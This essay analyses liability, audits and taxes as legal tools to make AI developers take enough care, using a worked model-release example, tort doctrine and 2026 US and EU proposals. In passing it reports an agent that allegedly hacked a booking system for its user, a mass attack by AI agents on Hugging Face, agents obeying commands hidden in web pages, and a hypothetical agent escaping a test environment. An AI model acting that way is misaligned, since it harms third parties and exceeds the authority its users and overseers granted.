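# Liability, Audits and Taxes as Legal Instruments for AI Safety

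## Why an AI company may take too little care, and what the law can do about it

Liability, audits and taxes are three legal instruments that governments can use to make companies take more care with risky products. Liability means that a company pays the people it injures. An audit means that an outsider checks the company's precautions. A tax here means a charge on the risky activity itself, which the company owes whether or not anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that liability and direct safety rules are the main ways to control risk across the economy, and that taxes aimed at harm are comparatively rare.

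Other safety-critical industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, but the equivalents for AI are "nascent or absent", according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts. For most risks, the experts put primary responsibility on governance bodies and developers (the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT).

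Developers already spend money on safety. The economic case for legal pressure is that they will spend less than would be best for society, because much of the harm they might cause would fall on others.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The idea goes back to Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. The factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the dirty air, so the factory charges too little for its goods and makes too much smoke.

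Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI models that make hacking easier. The attacks cause direct losses and legal costs, and afterwards the victims and others spend more on insurance and on securing their systems. The developer pays hardly any of this, so it gives these costs little weight when deciding whether to release the model and who may use it.

Companies have some commercial incentive to avoid harming their customers, because a customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop paying for it. That incentive is missing when the victim is not a customer, as may be the case for a hospital whose network goes down because a stranger used an AI model to attack it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the same distinction and predicts that companies will underinvest in preventing harm to non-customers. It gives the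 example of a company that sincerely wants a facial recognition system nobody can misuse, but may find that the safeguards cost more than they bring in as long as no law holds it responsible for the misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the incentive to prevent harm weakens further when the harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

Markets give AI developers some incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies, which build products on it. Those companies lose money when their products misbehave, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the developer recovers some of its safety spending through higher fees. But the developer and the companies bargain over those fees, so the developer keeps only a share of the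 value its safety work creates. It may therefore invest less than would be best even for the industry as a whole. The model covers everyday failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. Market pressure is probably strongest for everyday failures, so a shortfall there suggests that markets may also provide too little incentive to prevent catastrophes.

The direct evidence that developers spend too little on safety is weaker than the theoretical case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. This suggests underspending but doesn't prove it, because the right amount of safety spending depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent.

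### How much care is enough

Before the 1960s, the only economic question people asked about accident law was how best to compensate victims. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, credits Ronald Coase and Guido Calabresi with pointing out that the law also changes how people behave before an accident. Calabresi's 1970 book gave accident law an aim that economists still use, which is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He also included the cost of running the legal system.

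On this view, the ideal number of accidents is not zero. A country could nearly abolish road deaths with a walking-pace speed limit, but none does, because people are not willing to give up that much to prevent them. Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic study of law, accepted the book's aim as a useful starting point but had many complaints about the rest. He objected that Calabresi called the existing system of negligence, under which people pay for harm only if they took less than reasonable care, "absurd", yet proposed no replacement and barely looked at how the system worked in practice.

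Shavell's survey turns this aim into a formula. Let *x* be the amount that a company spends on precaution, where precaution covers anything it spends or gives up to make harm less likely or smaller. (Delay counts: a developer that holds a model back for another month of testing gives up a month of sales.) Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an accident at that level of precaution, and *H* the loss that the accident would cause. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. The task is then to choose *x* so as to minimise

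*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

More precaution raises the first term and lowers the second. Shavell assumes that each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, which is usually true because a sensible company takes the cheap and effective precautions first. The best level is the one where the last dollar of precaution reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. Below that level, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it, less.

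*H* is an amount of money even when the harm is death. Economists estimate the value of a life from how much money people accept to bear small risks of death. In Posner's example, a person wants $500 to bear a one in ten thousand chance of dying, which implies a value of $5 million per life. He reports a median of $7 million across studies of Americans. At that rate, a loss of $10 billion equals roughly 1,400 deaths.

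The danger a company creates depends on both how carefully it works and how much of the risky activity it does, which economists call its activity level. A careful driver who covers 50,000 miles a year may be a bigger hazard than a careless one who drives only on Sundays. Under Shavell's rule, one more unit of activity is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains after proper care. People tend to forget this remaining harm, but good precautions rarely eliminate a risk.

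### A release with three levels of precaution

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will earn it $300 million before the costs below. An accident, such as a large cyberattack that the model makes possible, would cost outsiders $10 billion. The developer can choose to take no precautions, standard precautions or thorough ones.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to outsiders | Total cost to society | Developer's profit if it bears none of the harm |
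|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Standard | $20 million | 1% | $100 million | $120 million | $280 million |
| Thorough | $50 million | 0.4% | $40 million | $90 million | $250 million |

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody can currently state the accident risk of a real release to a fraction of a percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

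Thorough precautions are best for society, at a total cost of $90 million. Moving from none to standard costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Moving from standard to thorough costs another $30 million and prevents another $60 million, a smaller return but still worth the spending. A fourth level that cost $80 million and cut the risk to 0.2% would prevent only $20 million more in expected harm for $30 million more in spending, so the developer would do better to stop at thorough.

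A developer that bears none of the harm considers only the last column and takes no precautions. This leaves it $50 million better off than the thorough option would, but raises expected harm to outsiders by $160 million. About 98 in 100 such releases pass without an accident, so a company can skip precautions for years and see nothing in its own record to suggest a problem.

A real company would lose customers, staff and perhaps the confidence of investors in an accident. Suppose these losses would cost the developer $1 billion. Its expected costs, including precautions, are then $20 million with no precautions, $30 million with standard ones and $54 million with thorough ones, so it still chooses none. Its own loss would have to exceed $2 billion for standard precautions to save it money, and $5 billion for thorough ones to become its cheapest option. The risk to its reputation therefore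 gives the developer some reason to take care, but in this example it would choose thorough precautions only if its own loss were more than half the harm to everybody else.

The activity level also matters. Suppose a second, minor release has the same risks and the same available precautions, but would earn only $70 million. Even with thorough precautions, its total cost to society would be $90 million, so it should not go ahead. A developer that pays for thorough precautions but not for the remaining harm would still release it, for a profit of $20 million.

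In the example only the developer can reduce the risk, but in practice the hospital can also patch its software. Calabresi advised placing legal responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Shavell cautions that this works well only where either side could prevent the accident alone. Where both need to act, the law has to keep both careful.

### When each instrument acts

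The law can intervene before a dangerous act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or after harm occurs (Shavell 2003, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*). For example, an inspector can refuse to let a hotel open without sprinklers, a regulator can fine it for operating without them even if no fire has broken out, and guests can sue after a fire. The table sorts the instruments for AI in a similar way and includes mandates and subsidies for comparison.

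| Instrument | What it is | When it acts | In the release example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The law orders companies to take a particular precaution. | Before harm | The law requires thorough precautions. |
| Subsidy | The state pays part of the cost of a precaution. | Before harm | The state covers some of the $50 million. |
| Audit | Someone outside the company examines whether its precautions or its models meet a standard. | Before harm | An auditor checks that the developer took the precautions it reports. |
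| Tax | The state charges for a risky activity, whether or not harm follows. | Before harm | The developer pays a charge when it releases the model. |
| Fine | A regulator makes a company pay for breaking a rule. | After the breach, with or without harm | The developer pays because it took standard precautions where the rule required thorough ones. |
| Damages | A court orders a company to compensate the people it injured. | After an injury | Outsiders sue for their $10 billion. |

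Liability law determines when a company owes damages. A company owes them under negligence only if it took less than reasonable care, but under strict liability it owes them however careful it was.

The instruments also affect the developer's decision in different ways. Taxes, fines and damages change what each row of the release example costs the developer. If its costs matched the total cost to society, thorough precautions would be its cheapest choice and nobody would need to order it to take them. A mandate tells the developer which precautions to take, so the state has to know which ones are right. A subsidy is weaker than it looks, because a developer that bears none of the harm saves nothing by being careful. The state would have to pay the entire $50 million before thorough precautions cost the developer no more than doing nothing. An audit alone doesn't change the developer's costs.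 It produces information, which the developer has a reason to care about only if the result might lead to a fine, a lost customer or a blocked release.

Shavell names three considerations for deciding when the state should act. Acting after the harm suits a state that knows less about the danger than the company does, because the harm is evidence of how dangerous the act was. Acting before the harm suits cases where the company could never pay for it. In the release example, the expected harm without precautions is $200 million, but the actual harm, if it happens, is $10 billion, and many companies could pay the first amount but not the second. The third consideration is administrative cost. Courts are needed only in the rare cases where something goes wrong, while auditors and tax officials are needed every time.

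### Choosing an instrument and predicting the response

Lawmakers face two separate questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to both. The first is which instrument to choose, given what the state can know, what the company can pay and what enforcement costs. The second is how companies will respond once the instrument is in place.

In the standard theory, the best legal instrument depends on the context. Shavell concludes that it could be any of the main methods or a mixture of them.

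The release example oversimplifies how a developer would respond, because its developer has no rivals or business partners. A real developer that delays release for testing may lose customers to one that does not, and it may be able to leave safety work to another company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a minimum safety standard that applies only to deployers, the companies that adapt a developer's model or build products on it. In their model, the developer can cut its own safety spending, knowing that the deployer must make up the difference to meet the standard. If the standard is weak, the final product can end up less safe than with no rule at all. Tsoy's model, which makes different assumptions about costs and competition between deployers, does not produce this effect. The two models differ on how companies would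 behave, and choosing the legal instrument carefully does not resolve that difference.

Beliefs about risk complicate the response further. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that taxes set to match the harm to society fall short of the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. Damages have a similar problem. Suppose a developer is certain to pay the full $10 billion after an accident, but sincerely believes that every probability in the release example is ten times too high. It would expect to pay $20 million with no precautions, $30 million with standard ones and $54 million with thorough ones, so it would choose none.

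*Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in August 2023, covers all three instruments. Its general background questions include how to design audits of systems that may be inscrutable and even deceitful. The private law section includes the question of how liability after the fact could limit large-scale risks, and the tax law section includes how to tax developers so that AI advances at a desirable pace. These are good questions, but they appear under separate headings, and none of the headings covers how the instruments compare.

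Studying liability, audits and taxes separately can mislead. Someone who studies only liability will find that a developer with $1 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of harm, and someone who studies only audits will find that auditors miss problems. Both findings are correct, but to decide what to do, a legislature also needs to know whether the instruments fail in the same cases. Comparing them can also reveal useful combinations. Faivre and Cen propose that revenue from an AI tax could pay for auditing capacity, and that companies that meet safety benchmarks could get a credit against the tax. Auditors would be well placed to judge which companies qualify for the credit.

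## Liability: making companies pay for harm after it happens

Suppose the accident in the release example happens. A criminal uses the new model to break into a hospital's network, the scanners go down for a week, and a patient dies because of a delayed diagnosis. The hospital and the patient's family can sue the developer under tort law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully injured them.

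In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. It applies to nearly everyone, including AI companies. By default, a company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. But courts have decided hardly any cases about the developers of general-purpose models, so lawyers have to reason from cases about barges, guns and chemicals.

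### The five parts of a claim

A victim who sues for negligence has to establish an injury, a duty, a breach, causation and damages, and loses if any of these is missing.

Death, bodily harm and property damage all count as injuries. Lost income without physical damage often does not, which is a problem for victims of cyberattacks, whose losses may be mostly lost income. The developer's duty of care is easier to show. The developer has never dealt with the hospital attacked using its model, but it could foresee that a model with hacking skills would endanger strangers. A contract can limit what the developer owes its customers, but not what it owes the hospital, which never signed one. Breach means that the developer took less than reasonable care.

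To prove causation in a civil court, the hospital has to show that, more likely than not, the attack would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. Showing that the criminal used the model is not enough. Suppose that reasonable care meant thorough precautions and the developer took only standard ones, so the chance of an accident was 1% instead of 0.4%. The missing precautions then account for six in ten accidents, and the hospital wins on the statistics alone. Now suppose that reasonable care meant standard precautions and the developer took none, so the chance was 2% instead of 1%. Half of these accidents would have happened anyway, which falls short of "more likely than not", so the hospital loses even though the developer took no precautions. Real cases also depend on the details of the particular attack, which may show that a specific safeguard would have stopped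 it.

The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. If the victims prove all this, the court values their losses and orders the developer to pay that amount. In the release example, the developer pays $10 billion if everyone who was hurt sues and wins.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide what care a barge owner owed, after a barge broke loose from a pier and damaged several other boats. He said that it depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how bad the damage would be if it did, and how burdensome the precautions were. Economists write this as

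*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss. A company that skips a precaution for which the inequality holds is negligent.

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so *P* must be the reduction in probability. For the step from standard to thorough precautions in the release example, *B* is $30 million, *P* is 0.6 percentage points and *L* is $10 billion. *P* × *L* is $60 million, which is more than *B*, so a developer that skips the step is negligent. The step from none to standard also costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, but the step to the hypothetical fourth level costs more, so reasonable care means taking thorough precautions.

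Juries usually decide what was reasonable, but they do not see Hand's formula. Research by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger suggests that laypeople give more weight to the expected harm, and less to the cost of precautions, than the formula does. When they know what others in the same position usually do, they rely on that more than on costs and benefits.

Courts also generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Following them does not rule out liability, however. In 1932 Hand found a tugboat owner liable for lacking a working radio that could have picked up a storm warning, even though few tugs carried one at the time, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. But a plaintiff who argues that an entire industry is careless needs experts to testify to that, and van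 der Merwe and colleagues note that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. If every developer takes the standard precautions, a court may well accept them as sufficient.

Voluntary promises could raise the standard of reasonable care. In September 2026, AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the document describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement. A victim's lawyer could offer it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable, even though it isn't a statute.

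Another weakness of negligence is that a company can reduce its legal exposure without reducing the risk. If a developer tests its model for hacking skills and writes down the results, the hospital's lawyers could use them as evidence against it, so the developer has a reason not to test or not to keep records. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could counter this by requiring developers to investigate and record risks, or by counting such records in the developer's favor.

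### Strict liability and the leaking tank car

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a breach. American courts apply it to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals.

A case about a leaking tank car shows how courts decide which activities carry strict liability. In January 1979, a car that the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid had filled with 20,000 gallons of flammable and toxic acrylonitrile began leaking in a rail yard near Chicago. Officials evacuated the area. The railroad that ran the yard, the Indiana Harbor Belt, spent about $980,000 on the cleanup and sued American Cyanamid. The railroad won on strict liability in the trial court, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1990.

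Richard Posner, the same judge who had so many complaints about Calabresi's book, wrote the opinion. He worked from six factors in a standard summary of American tort law:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how bad the harm could be
- whether due care could prevent it
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

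Posner treated negligence as the default. He argued that strict liability makes sense where care can't prevent an accident but the company could move the activity, change it or do less of it. The leak did not meet these conditions. Somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car, and a carefully maintained car very rarely leaks. Rerouting the chemical around cities was not practical either, because the rail hubs are in cities. The railroad would therefore have to prove negligence.

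The release example only partly fits the opinion. Due care removes four-fifths of the risk, which favors negligence. But the remaining 0.4% chance of a $10 billion loss is substantial, and a developer could avoid it by releasing the model to fewer people or not at all, which favors strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, since only a few firms do it and the harm could be very large. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also tend not to impose strict liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, as happens when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download.

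### Product liability

Product liability law covers people injured by defective products. It is only partly strict, although lawyers often call it strict liability. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful the factory was. If the complaint is about the design of every bottle, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which involves weighing costs and benefits much as Hand's test does.

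Nearly every complaint about an AI model concerns its design or its warnings, since every user gets a copy of the same model. A plaintiff might say that the developer should have trained the model to refuse hacking requests or monitored accounts for them. The developer would answer that these safeguards were too costly or made the model less useful. So even a "strict" product claim could become an argument about whether the developer took reasonable care.

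Courts also have to decide whether AI is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that software was most often not considered a product unless it came inside a physical one. That may be changing. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a judgment on whether the chatbot was defective.

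### What each rule does to the release decision

The table shows what the developer in the release example would expect to pay, counting both precautions and damages. It assumes that everyone entitled to damages receives them in full.

| Precautions | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require thorough care | Negligence, if courts accept standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
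| Standard | $20 million | $120 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| Thorough | $50 million | $90 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Cheapest choice** | None | Thorough | Thorough | Standard |

Strict liability and a well-judged negligence rule both lead the developer to take thorough precautions. Under strict liability, the court does not need to know what those precautions are, because the developer, which knows more about its own model, works out which ones are worth taking. Under negligence, if the court requires too little, the developer takes only standard precautions, and outsiders bear $100 million of expected harm.

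The choice of rule also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Under strict liability, the minor release would earn only $70 million and leave the developer with an expected loss of $20 million, so it would drop the plan. Under negligence, it could take thorough precautions, owe nothing for the remaining accidents and release the model at a profit. Courts could in principle find the release itself negligent, but they seldom examine how much of an activity a company should do.

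Strict liability also gives companies more reason than negligence does to invent new safeguards. Suppose $10 million of research would produce a safeguard that cuts the remaining risk from 0.4% to 0.2%, preventing $20 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would fund the research because it would save that $20 million. A developer that already meets the negligence standard would save nothing, because no court would have blamed it for lacking a safeguard that did not exist. It may even worry that inventing one would raise the standard for its next release.

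Strict liability can lead a developer to cancel a worthwhile release, because the developer must pay for all the harm but may collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the minor release also brought $50 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, such as patients of doctors who learn something from the model. The total benefit would be $120 million and the total cost $90 million, so the release should go ahead. A strictly liable developer would still cancel it. Van der Merwe and colleagues rightly raise this as a reason for caution about strict liability, but their argument doesn't show how large such unpaid benefits are for any real model. If they are large, a subsidy would encourage them more directly than sparing the developer from paying for accidents.

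### When victims go unpaid

The results in the table depend on victims getting paid. If strict liability applies but victims are paid in only a share *q* of accidents, the developer expects to pay $200 million × *q* with no precautions, $20 million plus $100 million × *q* with standard ones, and $50 million plus $40 million × *q* with thorough ones.

| Share of accidents in which victims get paid | None | Standard | Thorough | Cheapest choice |
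|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $120 million | $90 million | Thorough |
| 60% | $120 million | $80 million | $74 million | Thorough |
| 40% | $80 million | $60 million | $66 million | Standard |
| 10% | $20 million | $30 million | $54 million | None |

The developer drops from thorough to standard precautions when the share falls below half, and from standard to none when it falls below a fifth.

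When some victims go unpaid, negligence gives a developer a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, provided that courts require thorough care. A developer that takes thorough precautions then owes nothing, so spending the extra $30 million removes all its liability instead of only making an accident less likely. It stays thorough until the share of accidents in which victims get paid falls below 30%. But that share will be lower under negligence, because victims must also prove a breach. If victims can establish everything else in 60% of accidents and can prove a breach in 40% of those, they get paid in 24%. The developer would then take standard precautions under negligence and thorough ones under strict liability.

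Several features of AI make a low share likely. The victim first has to discover that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Even if she does, a developer, a cloud provider, the company that customized the model and the user may all have played a part in the theft.

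When someone misuses a model to commit a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. American courts mostly accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have weakened it by publishing warnings about misuse. But courts interpret "foreseeable" flexibly. Some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for shootings that were clearly foreseeable, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society, and states differ. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar variation between states for AI.

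When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, causes harm, there may be no criminal to blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects disputes over agents that follow an ambiguous instruction, exceed their authority through a software error, or obey commands that an outsider has hidden in a web page.

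Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, add to both problems. The developer keeps no record of what users do, so there may be nothing to link an attack to its model. It also can't withdraw the model after discovering a flaw. Users can remove the safeguards, which makes it unclear who should pay for any harm that follows. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that holds the original developer responsible unless somebody else "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. Removing the safeguards is a substantial change, but it is so common that a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Under this wording, the developer of an open-weight model might remain liable for most of what people do with it.

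Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If the $10 billion loss fell equally on two million small businesses, each would lose $5,000, less than a lawyer would charge to pursue the claim. Class actions help when the victims' cases are alike, but they help less when the victims live in several countries or when tort law doesn't recognize the harm as an injury, as with interference in an election.

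Courts are also slow. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first. Delay alone can change the developer's choice. For a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a bill due in eight years is equivalent to paying 47% of it today. In the release example, unless the court adds interest, standard precautions would still be the developer's cheapest option even if it were certain to pay after eight years.

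Because these obstacles compound, a victim with an 80% chance of overcoming each of four obstacles has about a 41% chance of being paid. Even a victim who wins can't collect more than the company has.

### What courts can do about missing proof

In its July 2026 argument for a strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) favors dropping the negligence standard because proving negligence is "an impossible burden" when developers make their design, training and safety choices in private. "Impossible" is too strong for the United States, where a plaintiff whose case survives the first motions can demand internal documents. But that process is expensive, and a victim needs enough evidence to survive those motions before it can begin.

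Two law professors whom Axios interviewed are more optimistic about existing law, for different reasons. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies as long as they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is a harder case to make while norms of AI safety are still forming. Even so, he expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

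Anat Lior of Drexel University says courts can find fault without understanding how a model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer from the circumstances that something was wrong with the car. She also thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

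Calo and Lior could both be right, because Calo is discussing which rule courts will choose and Lior is discussing how victims can satisfy it. Lior's inference works best where the AI does something that no properly functioning system would do. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company looks a lot like a car running a red light. The hospital in the release example has a harder case, because the model wrote working code for a user who asked for it, and the attack doesn't show whether the developer had taken standard precautions or thorough ones.

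### The law in December 2026

Many current disputes stem from an attack by roughly a thousand OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack, according to Axios. Separately, OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". Patients have also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied them care their doctors recommended. The lawyer Bexis (2025) noted that no court had ruled on liability in the chatbot cases as of December 2025.

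The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9, 2026, the administration's new AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences. None of this creates a new right to sue, so an injured person would still sue the developer or the user under state tort law, normally for negligence or a defective product. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the Federal Trade Commission could also act against AI companies under its power over unfair and deceptive practices.

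There is a decent case for leaving much of this to the courts. Judges can assess each accident with hindsight, whereas a regulator has to write rules in advance for a technology that keeps changing. Fifty state court systems are also harder for an industry to capture than one agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues make both points but would still choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents establish how careful developers have to be.

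Criminal law has a more specific gap, because prosecutors in hacking cases often have to prove intent, and the man who wanted a place in a fitness class presumably did not intend to hack anything. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy put forward around the start of October 2026, would address this gap. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Act would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the details. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and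 state attorneys general could bring cases.

For developers, this is close to a negligence rule with a knowledge requirement added. After so many public incidents, a frontier developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents can hack, so a case would probably depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested going further by letting consumers sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents, with strict liability where an attack causes serious physical injury or death.

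Other proposals concern private lawsuits. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 7, 2026). Developers have the least commercial reason to protect these victims. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims over AI in federal court. Bexis lists four grounds for these claims: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft similarly combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. It would also cover financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish, according to Mondaq. Covering financial loss matters for cyberattacks because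 the ordinary rules often exclude purely financial harm.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed an earlier bill in June 2025 that would instead protect developers from some civil suits if they publish their models' design specifications (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability*, 2025). Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields weaken the incentive to do more than the condition requires. In the release example, a shield for any developer that takes standard precautions would have the same effect as a court that accepts industry custom as sufficient care.

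The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim compensation from the manufacturer for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, or the company refuses to disclose evidence, a court can presume some of what the claimant must prove. The directive exempts open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

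Only individuals can claim under the directive. After an attack like the one in the release example, the dead patient's family could use it, but the hospital would have to sue under national law and usually prove fault. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants like the hospital. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

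### Evidence on care and innovation

AI liability law is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, so the evidence comes from other industries. Cars offer a fairly direct test of whether liability makes people more careful. Starting in the 1970s, some American states adopted no-fault insurance, which limits drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared the states from 1970 to 1998 and found that the reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by several percent. Drivers responded to liability even though they also risk being hurt in the accidents they cause. A developer that releases a dangerous model has less to lose from the harm itself, so liability might matter more to it, provided it expects to pay.

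The best-known study of liability and innovation, published in 1993 by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, examined how product liability costs related to research spending and new products across American manufacturers. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went together with more product research, and at the average level in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%. At very high levels, the effect turned negative. The pattern was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design away the defects that people sue over.

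This is some evidence against the claim that any liability will stifle AI development, but it doesn't show at what level liability starts to do damage. Viscusi and Moore compared industries that differ in many ways besides their liability costs. Those industries could also estimate what they would owe from long records of claims, which AI developers don't have.

A study of medical implants is more worrying for AI. Around 1990, a wave of lawsuits over failed jaw and breast implants reached the large chemical companies that supplied the plastics. Implants were a tiny part of their business, and several stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patenting of implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly.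 A developer that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses resembles those suppliers. It might stop selling to hospitals if they brought in little revenue but most of the lawsuits.

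## Harms too large to pay for: insurance, bonds and punitive damages

The chemical companies that stopped supplying implant makers had a lot to lose in court, but a startup that releases a dangerous model may have very little. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if the damages a court would award exceed its assets and insurance. Such a company has a weak reason to be careful even if every victim sues and wins.

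*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that people take too little care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 than one that would make him liable for $30,000, because either would take everything he has. He therefore minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *x* is his spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *A* is his assets and *H* is the harm. Because *A* is smaller than *H*, he spends too little on precautions.

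### How much a developer needs to have at stake

Suppose the developer in the release example has $4 billion and faces strict liability. An accident would bankrupt it. Its expected costs are $80 million with no precautions (a 2% chance of losing $4 billion), $60 million with standard precautions and $66 million with thorough ones, so it chooses standard precautions.

Standard precautions are worthwhile for the developer only if it has more than $2 billion at stake, and thorough ones only above $5 billion. These thresholds are the same as for a developer that risks only its own customers and reputation.

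If courts require thorough care, a negligence rule lowers the threshold from $5 billion to $3 billion, because spending the extra $30 million then removes the whole 1% chance of bankruptcy.

| Developer's assets | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence, if courts require thorough care |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2 billion | None | None |
| $2 billion to $3 billion | Standard | Standard |
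| $3 billion to $5 billion | Standard | Thorough |
| Over $5 billion | Thorough | Thorough |

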